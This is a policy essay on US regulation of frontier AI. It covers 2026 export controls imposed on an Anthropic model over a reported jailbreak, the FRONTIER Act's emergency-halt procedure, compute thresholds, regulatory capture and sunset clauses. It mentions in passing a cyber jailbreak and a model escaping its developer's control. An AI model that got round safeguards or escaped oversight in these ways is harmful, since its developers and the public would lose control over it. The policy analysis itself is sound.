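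The government gave several reasons for the export controls on Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he had refused. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official said other companies' models were not covered because none had reached Mythos's capability.

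Anthropic disputed much of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, partly because the government did not have to publish its evidence.

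Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the order the next day. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), he argued that:

- the public learned of the decision from Anthropic, when the government should have announced it;
- no developer could have planned for the order, because hardly anyone expected officials to use export controls in this way;
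- the government's legal authority was doubtful;
- the government should treat like cases alike, and other companies also offered models with advanced hacking abilities.

Frazier's last complaint is close to Buchanan's generality principle, though Frazier does not cite Buchanan. The evidence for the complaint is mixed. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones and a Chinese one, and found that all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. That suggests the government had little reason to single out Fable 5 for this flaw. However, officials may have worried less about the flaw than about what the next jailbreak would unlock in a more capable model. OpenAI was also under pressure, having gone through government reviews that it called unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*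 (2026).

The complaint about legal authority is stronger. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users from listed countries, but his order covered foreigners from every country. He also had to treat access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is hard to justify. Someone who chats with a model online never sees its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the legally required public notice process. A legal technology company sued five days later.

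The dispute ended in negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls four days later. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and a significant amount of computing power. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

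Some of these promises may well make AI safer. But Anthropic made them to officials who could switch off its main product, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also already in court with the government. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Because the June order had no written standard, nobody can check whether a more obedient company would have been treated the same way.

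The affair also began with a tip from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, as the foreign policy think tank CEPA notes. The public accounts contain no evidence that Amazon meant to hurt a rival, and as an investor it stood to lose from the order. According to one report, the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. Still, if an official can use this power within a day of a phone call, a competitor that did want to hurt a rival could take advantage of it.

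The affair led some free-market critics to see more merit in legislation. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter article by writers who had opposed licensing for frontier models, warned that the country might be heading for something far worse. An article from the Cato Institute cautiously welcomed a draft federal law on AI because it could replace officials' discretionary decisions with light, predictable regulation. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute.

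### A power to halt, with deadlines

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that is present or impending.

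The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe what made the model dangerous, the conditions for lifting it, and any correction that would remove the risk.

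The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The Secretary would also have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. If the Secretary failed to decide, no final order could follow, and the provisional order would lapse after 45 days.

A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that point.

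| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its preliminary basis to Congress |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
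| 225 | The first renewal lapses |
| 315 | The second renewal lapses |
| 405 | The third renewal lapses |

A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for about 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. A developer that applied on day 0 would have a hearing decision by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse seven days later, reducing the maximum to 127 days. The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Each can add up to 90 days, so a third renewal could extend the longest halt past a year, to 405 days.

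The Secretary would have to lift an order once its stated conditions were met or the imminent risk had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could face ten years in prison. The federal government, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. A developer could sue to stop any action taken on that ground outside Section 8.

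Under this procedure, a developer would know the accusation, the evidence and how to resolve the case, which is much more than it would learn under the June directive. Rivals and the public would learn less than the developer, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

### How strong are the limits?

A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it, unless it claimed that section 8, or the Secretary's position under the Act, violates the Constitution. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under section 8, the Secretary could have kept the model off the market for all of that time with a single provisional order, which the developer could have challenged only on those constitutional grounds.

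The argument for keeping judges out at first is that a judge might lift the halt on a dangerous model before anyone understood the danger. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a catastrophe seems. Suppose a model is worth $20 million a day to its users and developer, so that a 45-day halt costs $900 million. If the halt would prevent a $50 billion disaster, it is worth imposing when the chance of that disaster is above 1.8 percent. A safety advocate may think the chance is often higher than that when an expert official warns of danger. A critic who thinks it is closer to one in a thousand will expect most halts to be expensive mistakes.

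The hearing is a weak substitute for a court. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision on the Secretary's own order. Section 8 does not define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is an easy test to pass.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could do so only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, even if they would have reached a different conclusion themselves. On a technical question about a new model, most judges would probably defer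 to the Secretary.

The Secretary would also hold this power alone, so k is 1 in Buchanan and Tullock's terms. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints this official and need only consult them. Letting one person decide makes sense on day 0, when delay could be disastrous. By day 315 there has been plenty of time to seek agreement, and the harm from a mistaken or vindictive halt has kept growing. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning would then favour requiring more people to approve each renewal, such as a judge, a panel or Congress. Under section 8 the Secretary still decides every time, though each new finding gives the developer another chance to go to court.

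The clause that binds the President also has a gap, because it covers only actions based wholly or in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason in June was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. An official who gave that reason again could argue that section 8 did not apply. The developer would answer that fear of a devastating cyberattack motivated the order, and a court would have to determine the official's real reason.

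All of these limits guard against a Secretary who acts too readily, but Section 8 does much less to prevent inaction. An outside evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the very largest developers must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an order but is never required to. That discretion could help a company with friends in the administration as much as it could hurt the company's rivals. Kydland and Prescott's problem also remains, because developers may doubt that any Secretary would switch off a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

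### Independence from the President

Congress could once also protect a regulator from political pressure by creating a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. It overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The case was about President Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission.

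Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, carry no executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a separate, narrow ruling that day, the Court found that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before it fired her, the National Constitution Center reports. An agency that could halt AI models would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from removal as it once did.

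FRONTIER's sponsors did not try to insulate the regulator from the President. The Secretary of Commerce is a cabinet member whom the President can fire at any time. If a Secretary refused to halt the model of a company the President disliked, the President could appoint someone more willing. The new Secretary would still need to write a finding that could survive in court, so it matters a great deal that the court's standard is weak.

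Legal independence was never a reliable defence against capture by industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of a regulator that kept newcomers out, was an independent commission. Protection from dismissal makes it harder for a President to use a regulator against opponents, but also harder for voters to remove one that has grown too close to the companies.

A body that only investigates can be vulnerable too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created under a 2021 executive order, brought officials and private experts together to study major cyberattacks and recommend ways to prevent more. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including this board's (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). In its memo, the department referred to ending "the misuse of resources".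 At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that had broken into telephone networks.

In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed board member said it had taken a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, another former member, expected that any replacements would have to start again. Moussouris was also the security expert Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to in 2026, and she concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity.

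The board was created by executive order, which a President can undo without Congress. But the dismissals also emptied committees that Congress had created and required, according to a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). An AI safety board created by statute would be harder to abolish, but the statute would not by itself stop an administration from dismissing the board's members halfway through an investigation.

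## How narrow can a mandate be when the technology keeps changing?

A legislature that distrusts an agency can restrict what it decides about as well as how it decides, by confining it to certain companies, harms and powers. The FRONTIER Act uses all three restrictions. Each one gives lobbyists less to ask for and the agency less room to expand. But legislators have to fix these limits in words and numbers, and in AI the numbers can go out of date within two years.

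### Which companies the law covers

Most frontier AI laws begin with a threshold for computing power. This approach is appealing, Caputo (2025) explains, because regulators can see which companies are gathering computing power on a large scale, the amount roughly predicts how capable a model will be, and the companies that use the most can best bear the cost of rules. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months.

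| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
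| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

The tiers make it harder for a large company to use the law against a start-up, because the expensive duties fall mainly on the large company. The tiers also give a company near a cut-off a reason to stay below it. Suppose the duties of a large developer cost $15 million a year. A company that has spent $995 million could avoid that cost for a while by postponing some research.

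The drafters closed some obvious loopholes. Spending counts however a company records it in its accounts, and a company must include its affiliates' revenue and spending. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary its parent owns directly, though a court might read it more broadly.

An earlier version had a larger loophole. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of a much longer bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for public comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft's size test measured only revenue, so it would have exempted a laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product on sale when investors valued it at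 $32 billion in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act fixes only part of this. Its lowest tier has no revenue test, but its higher tiers cover only companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor, register, or report on a model it used only internally. Dropping the revenue test would close the gap without bringing in small companies, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small.

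### A line that can only move up

The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and could raise but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take account of advances in efficiency, but those advances are mostly a reason to lower the computing threshold.

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls fourfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take

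C(t) = 10²⁶ / 4ᵗ

operations after t years. That is 2.5 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 6 × 10²⁴ after two. A developer could then match today's threshold models with a sixteenth of the computing, and the law would not apply to it. Only a sixteenfold cut in the threshold would bring such models back in.

The fourfold rate is an assumption, though a reasonable one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep secret how much computing they use for training.

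| Assumed yearly fall | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 50-fold | 4.0 × 10²² |

A constant rate may also be the wrong model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. If so, developers working well below the threshold would gain less than the table implies.

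A developer can also use less computing through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computing. The bill's definition of a frontier model does not count the teacher's computing. Yet the drafters evidently knew about distillation, because an emergency order against a model would normally extend to later models trained largely on its outputs.

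The opposite danger is that a fixed compute threshold will come to cover small firms, as Dean Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, today's largest run would be a twentieth the size of the largest in two years. Computing is also getting cheaper: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much each year. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million now, they would cost about $27 million in five years and $7 million in ten.

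Small firms might be covered sooner, because the count includes the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning. A start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a freely available model might qualify as a frontier developer if a court decided it had "trained" the resulting model.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as models with that ability become cheaper to train. Barnett (2026) takes this view in *The Closing Window* and adds that thresholds would eventually stop working if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. If the danger is that new abilities surprise an unprepared society, the threshold should rise with the frontier, where Ball argues society is least prepared. Both dangers are probably real, and a single threshold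 can't track both.

The ban on lowering the thresholds guards well against an agency that wants to regulate more companies. It also stops a large developer from persuading officials to bring its smaller rivals under the law. But it invites corrosive capture, because the only change companies can win from the agency is relief. Companies just above a threshold have the most to gain from raising it.

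Only Congress could lower the line, and Congress is slow. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress could instead let the agency raise or lower the line by a limited amount at each review. A twofold limit would constrain the agency, but it would fall far behind a sixteenfold change.

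### Regulating companies instead of models

One response to these problems is to base rules on developers instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier law should apply to large AI developers and everything risky they do. They point to California's vetoed SB 1047, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, even though it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Such models also improve when they have more time to reason, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

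Even the amount of computing used to train a model is open to dispute. A company may use computing to generate artificial training data, restart a run that failed halfway, or let a model keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these should count toward a threshold, and expect companies near the threshold to choose the answers that keep them below it. Regulators would then have to investigate how companies train their models, at considerable cost and with little gain in safety.

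Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from a particular model. It might guard its research secrets badly, fail to screen employees, or quietly abolish the committee that oversees safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law often regulates as whole institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory usually doesn't make that medicine more dangerous.

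Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and spending changes less quickly. A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, an attempt to do this would be easy to spot.

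The FRONTIER Act borrows the spending test but still relies on a compute threshold for individual models. A company's spending matters only after it has begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its safety framework has to cover only models above that threshold. A very large developer could release an unusually efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing a report on it, and the emergency power would not apply to that model.

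Company-based rules also leave a gap, because dangerous abilities may spread to many developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have "any very good answer" to this. They recommend strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack, which would help no matter who built the model.

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praised the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Public choice theory suggests an objection to this focus, because a handful of companies is the kind of group that Olson expected to organize most easily. They would deal with one Under Secretary, who would depend on them for information. The bill also leaves room for individual bargains, since large developers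 must summarise the risks of their internal models every three months or on another reasonable schedule that a company proposes and the Under Secretary accepts.

Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a proposal to have AI developers regulate themselves through a body with legal powers, and that one of the main criticisms is the same worry about capture by industry.

A short list of companies also fits badly with Buchanan's generality principle, since legislators know whom they are regulating. But full generality would probably do more harm, because requiring audits of every developer would create the barrier to entry that free-market critics fear. It would be better to keep the exemption for small firms and remove the private bargains by giving every company in a tier the same duties and deadlines.

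### Which harms count

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, which are to:

- help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available;
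- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition keeps many interest groups away from the agency. Lawyers who lose work to AI, or newspapers that lose readers, can't ask it to halt a model on those grounds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the European Union's broader approach covers violations of rights and environmental harm. That breadth gives more groups a reason to lobby.

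Companies and officials could still argue over what the words mean. Suppose a model acting alone tricks two million people out of $1,000 each. The total is $2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, none comes close to the limit. An official who wanted to act could call the whole campaign one incident, and the company would argue that each theft is a separate one.

A company could also argue that a dangerous answer was already public, because the definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere. The drafters limited this argument by not counting information available only from other AI models as public. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which keeps the agency out of military decisions but prevents it from objecting to dangerous government uses.

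Anyone with the training records can count operations, but the risk of future deaths has to be estimated. The bill does not say how likely 50 deaths must be before the risk is "material", so an official has to judge, even though the bill gives a number.

Pressure to widen a narrow mandate can come quickly. A month after the bill was introduced, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, was seeking to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such additions may be sensible, but each one gives companies and officials another rule to fight over.

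### What the agency may do

An agency with few powers can do few favours for the companies it regulates. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license evaluators, review incident reports and keep a register of large developers. Developers would have to register but would not need approval before releasing a model, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing to register a developer that files its statement and pays the fee. The federal Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general would have to go to court to collect a penalty. The Secretary of Commerce would hold the power to halt a model.

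The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to demand documents or question witnesses, which helps companies that want to avoid scrutiny. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment, but only of a very large developer, so it would be hard to contradict a smaller company that claimed to have stopped just short of 10²⁶ operations.

An ambitious agency could also stretch its powers. The bill lists subjects that the framework requirements must cover "at a minimum", so the Under Secretary could add others, such as a rule that every framework must forbid the release of a model until it passes a certain test. Developers have to comply with their own frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of violation, so the agency would have created something close to pre-approval without a vote in Congress. A developer could sue, and would have a better chance of winning than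 before 2024, when federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

### An open standard behind the closed numbers

Evaluators of the very large developers must judge whether each company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the bill's most open-ended phrase. A company meets this standard if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

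Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year, and its worst possible accident would cost $1 trillion. An evaluator who puts the yearly chance of that accident at 1 percent will estimate an expected loss of $10 billion a year and approve the precautions. Another who puts it at 3 percent will estimate $30 billion and reject them. Since no such accident has happened, there is no track record to show which evaluator is right.

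Weighing benefits may also favour established companies. If two companies have equally risky models, the one with more customers can point to larger benefits and pass with weaker precautions. More customers may also mean more misuse, but the danger from theft of the model does not depend on how many people use it.

Safety advocates have a good reason to want such a standard anyway. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. Fixed numbers, such as a limit on training operations, can't fill that role because they are only stand-ins for danger. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule relies unsuccessfully on a stand-in for what legislators care about. The open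 standard addresses the danger itself, so it would not go out of date when training methods change.

The drawback is that officials regain discretion, mostly through the evaluators' licences. The Under Secretary may license an evaluator only after finding its methods adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the evaluator verified fall short, unless the evaluator had recommended adequate corrections and the developer ignored them. An evaluator that wants to stay in business will therefore try to guess what the Under Secretary considers acceptable.

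The developer faces less pressure. The bill lets it be penalised for refusing to hire an evaluator, withholding access or failing to answer a report, but lists no penalty for falling short of the standard. The standard applies only to very large developers, so a mistaken judgement is unlikely to ruin a start-up. But these developers can also best afford to dispute what their models' benefits are worth.

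## Do sunset and review clauses keep a rule from outliving its purpose?

A rule can suit the technology when officials write it and be useless ten years later. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, gives the example of the warning triangles that American truckers must set out when they stop beside a road. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this, and warning lights on the truck could do the same job, but some unions wanted to keep the rule. With a sunset clause, the unions would have had to persuade someone to renew it.

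### Who needs a majority

A federal law with no expiry date stays in force until the House, the Senate and the President agree to repeal it, or until two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Because 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills, they can usually prevent a repeal. Under a sunset clause, the law expires unless both chambers vote to renew it, so 41 senators can usually end it by blocking the renewal.

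In 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed in a letter to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, which he had calculated as the length of a generation. He argued that factions, bribery and personal interests would obstruct later generations trying to repeal bad laws, so a law with a time limit was "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Madison replied that property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and that people would fight over which laws to revive. Supporters and critics of sunset clauses still make much the same arguments.

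Legislators can put an expiry date on several different things.

| What expires | What happens if legislators do nothing |
|---|---|
| A whole law | Companies' duties end, and so do the powers to enforce them |
| An agency | The office closes, but duties in other laws may remain with nobody to enforce them |
| A single power | Officials lose that power, and the rest of the law continues |
| A preemption of state law | States can regulate the subject again |
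| Nothing, because the law has only a review clause | An official or auditor writes a report, and the law continues |

Companies often want preemption because it spares them from following many different state laws. When a preemption is about to expire, they therefore need a majority to renew it, just as supporters of a safety duty need one to renew the duty. A review clause leaves the burden on the law's opponents, who get a report they can quote but still have to find the votes for repeal. Expiry can also apply to an official's decision instead of a law, as with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which lapse after 45 or 90 days.

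### How long would a rule last?

Suppose legislators must renew a rule every three years, and each renewal has probability p. The rule gets one term for certain, a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. Its expected life in years is

3 × (1 + p + p² + …) = 3 / (1 − p).

At p = 0.9 this comes to an average of 30 years, but a few rules that last a century raise that average, and just over half of all rules would be gone by year 21. A rule that people still need has to be renewed four times to last 15 years, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

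| Chance of each renewal | Expected life | Chance of surviving four renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 years | 6% |
| 70% | 10 years | 24% |
| 80% | 15 years | 41% |
| 90% | 30 years | 66% |
| 95% | 60 years | 81% |
| 99% | 300 years | 96% |

These figures make no distinction between useful and useless rules, but a sunset clause is valuable only if legislators can tell them apart. Suppose rules come up for renewal every three years, and legislators renew a useful rule nine times in ten and an outdated one half the time. A rule that became outdated at the start of a term would last another six years on average, compared with 60 years for a permanent rule with a 5 percent chance of repeal every three years. But a useful rule would have a 34 percent chance of lapsing within 12 years. That risk is worth taking for a rule about warning triangles. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, it depends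 on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the rule reduces the danger.

Olson's theory suggests that legislators may renew the wrong rules. In the earlier example of five firms and a rule that kept rivals out, a three-year renewal would be worth $300 million to each firm, so a $4 million share of the same lobbying campaign would bring an expected $30 million. Each user on the other side would have $9 at stake. The firms would campaign against renewing a sound safety rule. A sunset clause could therefore leave the captured rule in place and remove the useful one.

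An expiry date makes a captured rule worth less to the firm that seeks it. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $100 million a year is worth $2 billion today if it continues forever, but only $272 million if it lasts three years. A firm would spend less to obtain the shorter rule, though it would have to spend again at each renewal.

A better argument for sunset clauses is that legislators will know more later. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognised risk, because they know little about the danger and a recent disaster may have frightened them into overreacting. A law that expires limits the damage from a mistake and requires legislators to reconsider it once they have evidence. This argument applies well to AI, provided that the law produces evidence before it expires.

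### Fifty years of state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, at the urging of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government. By 1981, 36 states had one. These laws typically listed agencies that would close on a set date unless the legislature voted to keep them open. The lists included many boards that license occupations, which were a good test because Stigler had argued that occupations use licences to keep newcomers out.

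Early sunset reviews had modest results. Common Cause reported in 1982 that states had closed nearly one in five of the about 1,500 bodies they reviewed, but many of those closed were small or inactive. The reviews also took legislators and staff a great deal of time. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney.

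Licences proved hard to remove. In 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported finding only eight cases over about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Some of those states later brought the licence back. Reviewers sometimes recommended ending a licence, but licence holders had far more reason to lobby than their customers did, as Olson would have predicted. Colorado closed its boxing commission in 1977, then created a new one in 2000.

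The evidence on regulation as a whole is more favourable. In a 2012 paper for the Mercatus Center, Russell Sobel and John Dove compared how the 50 states review their regulations and found that sunset provisions had the clearest association with lighter regulation. But states that dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt sunset provisions, so the provisions may not have caused the difference.

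Texas has one of the most thorough systems. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, consists of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. It reviews about 130 agencies, most of them once every 12 years, and recommends whether to keep, change or close each one. By the early 2020s the commission counted about 40 agencies that the state had abolished and about 50 that it had merged into others. It estimated the total savings at about $1 billion, but it was judging its own work, and the sum is small beside a state budget that now exceeds $100 billion a year. The commission may do more good through the changes it recommends to agencies that stay open, because legislators have to pass a bill on each agency anyway and can include the changes in it.

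Because an agency closes if its renewal bill fails, the bill gives leverage to anyone who wants to bargain over something else. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which regulates doctors, and four other agencies were due to close. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used their renewal bill as leverage for unrelated measures, including limits on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a renewal, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the medical board open. Legislators eventually renewed the agencies but did not pass the bathroom bill.

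Two years later, Texas legislators disagreed about whether to move the regulation of plumbers to another agency, and neither side's plan passed. Under the sunset clause, the plumbing board would then have closed and the state would have stopped licensing plumbers, which hardly anyone had proposed. The clause was meant to return such decisions to the legislature, but Governor Greg Abbott made this one alone, keeping the board open until 2021 with an executive order based on his disaster powers after Hurricane Harvey.

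Texas also allows an agency up to a year to wind down after its closing date, which gives legislators time to correct a mistake. If a federal AI law had no such period, a failed renewal vote could immediately end developers' duty to report accidents.

### What Congress renews

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which included 16 surveillance provisions that would expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress extended it seven times between 2005 and 2011, sometimes for only a few weeks.

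In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The next year a federal privacy board reported that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. When section 215 was about to expire again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in March 2020 it let the power lapse. The expiry date gave opponents an opportunity they would otherwise have lacked, but Congress had renewed the power seven times before the public knew how the agency was using it.

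Sunset clauses can also end useful laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust and other lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, expired on 1 October 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a long-term renewal was still held up in June, partly because of political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency. Some Republicans had accused the agency of helping to censor speech online, a complaint that had little to do with whether companies should be able to warn one another about hackers.

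For preemption, the best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. People who want Congress to preempt state AI laws often cite it. The Center for American Progress (2025) answers that the tax law covered one well-defined activity and had a sunset provision, unlike the broad ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. But Congress repeatedly extended the tax law past its three-year limit, with a lapse of about a year that began in November 2003, and made it permanent in 2016. An industry that wanted the preemption asked for each extension.

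### Paying for each renewal

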